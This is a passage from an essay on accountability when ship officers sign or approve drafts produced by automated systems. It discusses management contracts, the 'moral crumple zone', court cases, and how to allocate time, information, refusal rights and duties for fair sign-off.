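The management contract divides some of these risks between owners and managers. BIMCO's AUTOSHIPMAN is a standard agreement for managing autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the agreement's definition of "Crew" includes operators ashore as well as seafarers. The parties name the owner, the manager or somebody else as the provider of the remote operations centre. They also set limits on where the ship may operate, based on the support that the centre and its network can give.

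The definition of "Crew" could determine who bears a large loss. Under BIMCO's older SHIPMAN 2009 contract, the manager is generally not liable to the owner for the crew's negligence, unless it results from the manager's own failure in providing the crew. An owner should check whether its AUTOSHIPMAN contract keeps this rule. If it does, the owner could bear the loss from an operator's careless approval, even though the operator works in the manager's own office.

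### The moral crumple zone and the capability gap

The people who design these arrangements, buy the software and decide how many ships an operator supervises rarely sign individual outputs. Critics of human approval argue that the signer therefore becomes a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, even with little control over what the system did, and that this protects the system's reputation.

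A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when a car nearly always drives itself. The driver was partly to blame, but only she was punished, even though Uber had designed her job.

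Leite Neves da Luz makes a related criticism of remote command at sea. He thinks the more precise risk is a "capability gap" rather than an absence of responsibility. In such a gap, someone has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. For example, masters are expected under the law of the sea to help people in distress. A master ashore may see a life raft on camera and want to help, but can't rescue anyone if the ship has no crew and no rescue equipment that works without one.

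The main reply is that a named person keeps accountability clear. Without one, the Company can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the data, and the ship's staff can say that they only pressed the button. *Ayinde* supports this reply, because the court could hold the barrister to account for the citations without finding out whether AI had written them, since she had put her name to the document.

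Jolly noted in *Fafalios* that having the master sign the Oil Record Book makes him more likely to detect irregularities and makes it easier to prove his part in any fraud. A master who signs without checking the page will detect nothing, but his signature will still link him to it and can still be useful to prosecutors.

The court cases only partly support the scapegoat objection. In *Libra*, the shipowner lost its claim even though the master had made the mistake. In the pollution prosecutions, the engineers had ordered illegal discharges, so they were hardly scapegoats for a machine, and the knowledge requirement protects honest signers. Scapegoating is a greater danger in less formal decisions, because a Company can dismiss an engineer, or decline to give her another contract, without proving that she knew anything was wrong.

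Whether blame is fair also depends on the particular output. If an engineer has ten minutes, an open sounding log and one separator entry to check, it is reasonable to blame her for missing a reading from the night before. If she has 60 drafts to sign in an hour and the screen hides the time of the reading, most of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work. An officer with 16 seconds to judge a turn is in an even worse position, and investigators would learn almost nothing about why the ship turned from her name on the approval.

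It is better to name more people than to remove the name, which would not help her and would leave the Company with nobody to ask. The person who bought the system, the one who accepted the latest update and the one who set the number of drafts per shift all made decisions that affected the error. In Britain, the Autonomous Vehicles Act 2024 divides liability between the users and developers of self-driving vehicles. Ships' officers have no equivalent law, so for now the Company has to set out much of the division itself.

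### What a fair sign-off requires

The signer needs enough time to do the check the Company says she does. If measuring a tank takes ten minutes and she has six drafts a day, the work schedule should include an hour for it. The Company should time a careful engineer doing the check, because the average time in the software's log may only measure how fast people click. When the signer has more drafts than she has time to check, she should be able to leave some unsigned and report why, and somebody should then help her or reduce the number of drafts. Legal deadlines for record entries still apply, so the help has to arrive the same day.

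She also needs enough information to disagree with the draft. For the separator entry, that means both soundings, their times and access to the original log. For a passage plan, the master needs to see the warnings the software considered as well as the route it chose, since the notice about shallow water in *Libra* was already on board. Leite Neves da Luz suggests that an explanation need not cover every step of a computation, as long as the person can judge whether the output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for.

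People need to be able to refuse a draft even when they are busy. If rejecting a draft takes a written report and a call from the office, while accepting it takes one click, most people will accept. Refusing should take about as little effort as signing, and the ship should have a way to carry on afterwards, such as a manual form or the previously approved route. The Company should also watch for people who never refuse anything. Superintendents should ask about a crew that rejects no drafts as readily as they ask about one that rejects more than the others.

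A log should record the software version, what the software proposed, what the screen showed, what the person changed, and when. This protects the signer as well as the Company. Under the Hague Rules, a carrier whose unseaworthy ship has caused a loss must prove that it took due care, which will be difficult if the only surviving record is the final plan. The Company should keep Oil Record Book drafts for three years, the same period as the book itself.

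A log can also unfairly make an engineer look careless if it shows only that she approved an entry in four seconds. If it also shows that 40 drafts were waiting, that she had reported the backlog twice and that the tank reading had no timestamp, investigators will have a much better idea of whom to question.

Finally, the Company should set out the division of duties in its safety management system. For ships with remote or autonomous functions, the MASS Code already calls for procedures that divide tasks between the people on board and the remote operations centre, as the P&I club Steamship Mutual tells its members. Waters and Ryan give an example of how to divide duties in a trial of a collision-avoidance system. The safety manager or designated person updates procedures and trains the crew, the IT department vets the supplier, the legal team deals with the flag state and insurers, the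 operations team compares the system's performance with existing practice, and the crew use the system and report back.

Their example doesn't name anyone who can switch the system off, which Ramsden recommends deciding in advance. It also leaves open who makes sure that the crew have time to check. A fuller division for a tool that drafts Oil Record Book entries might look like this:

| Duty | Person |
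|---|---|
| Check each draft against the soundings, then sign, correct or refuse it | Engineer in charge of the operation |
| Verify signed entries, and ask for help if there are too many to read | Master |
| Stop using the tool on one ship | Chief engineer or master, without asking the office |
| Stop using it across the fleet | A named superintendent, with a deputy |
| Test each update before it reaches the ships | A named IT manager, with an engineer who has kept the book |
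| Provide enough time and staff for the checks | The manager who sets the ship's crewing |
| Read the refusals, corrections and backlog reports every month | Designated person ashore |
| Tell the Company about known faults within a fixed number of days | Software maker, under its contract |

The people in the right-hand column should agree to the list before the tool goes on board. If the crewing manager says the engineer has no time to check the soundings, the Company has to find that time or stop using the tool, because the engineer will have to sign whether or not they have checked.
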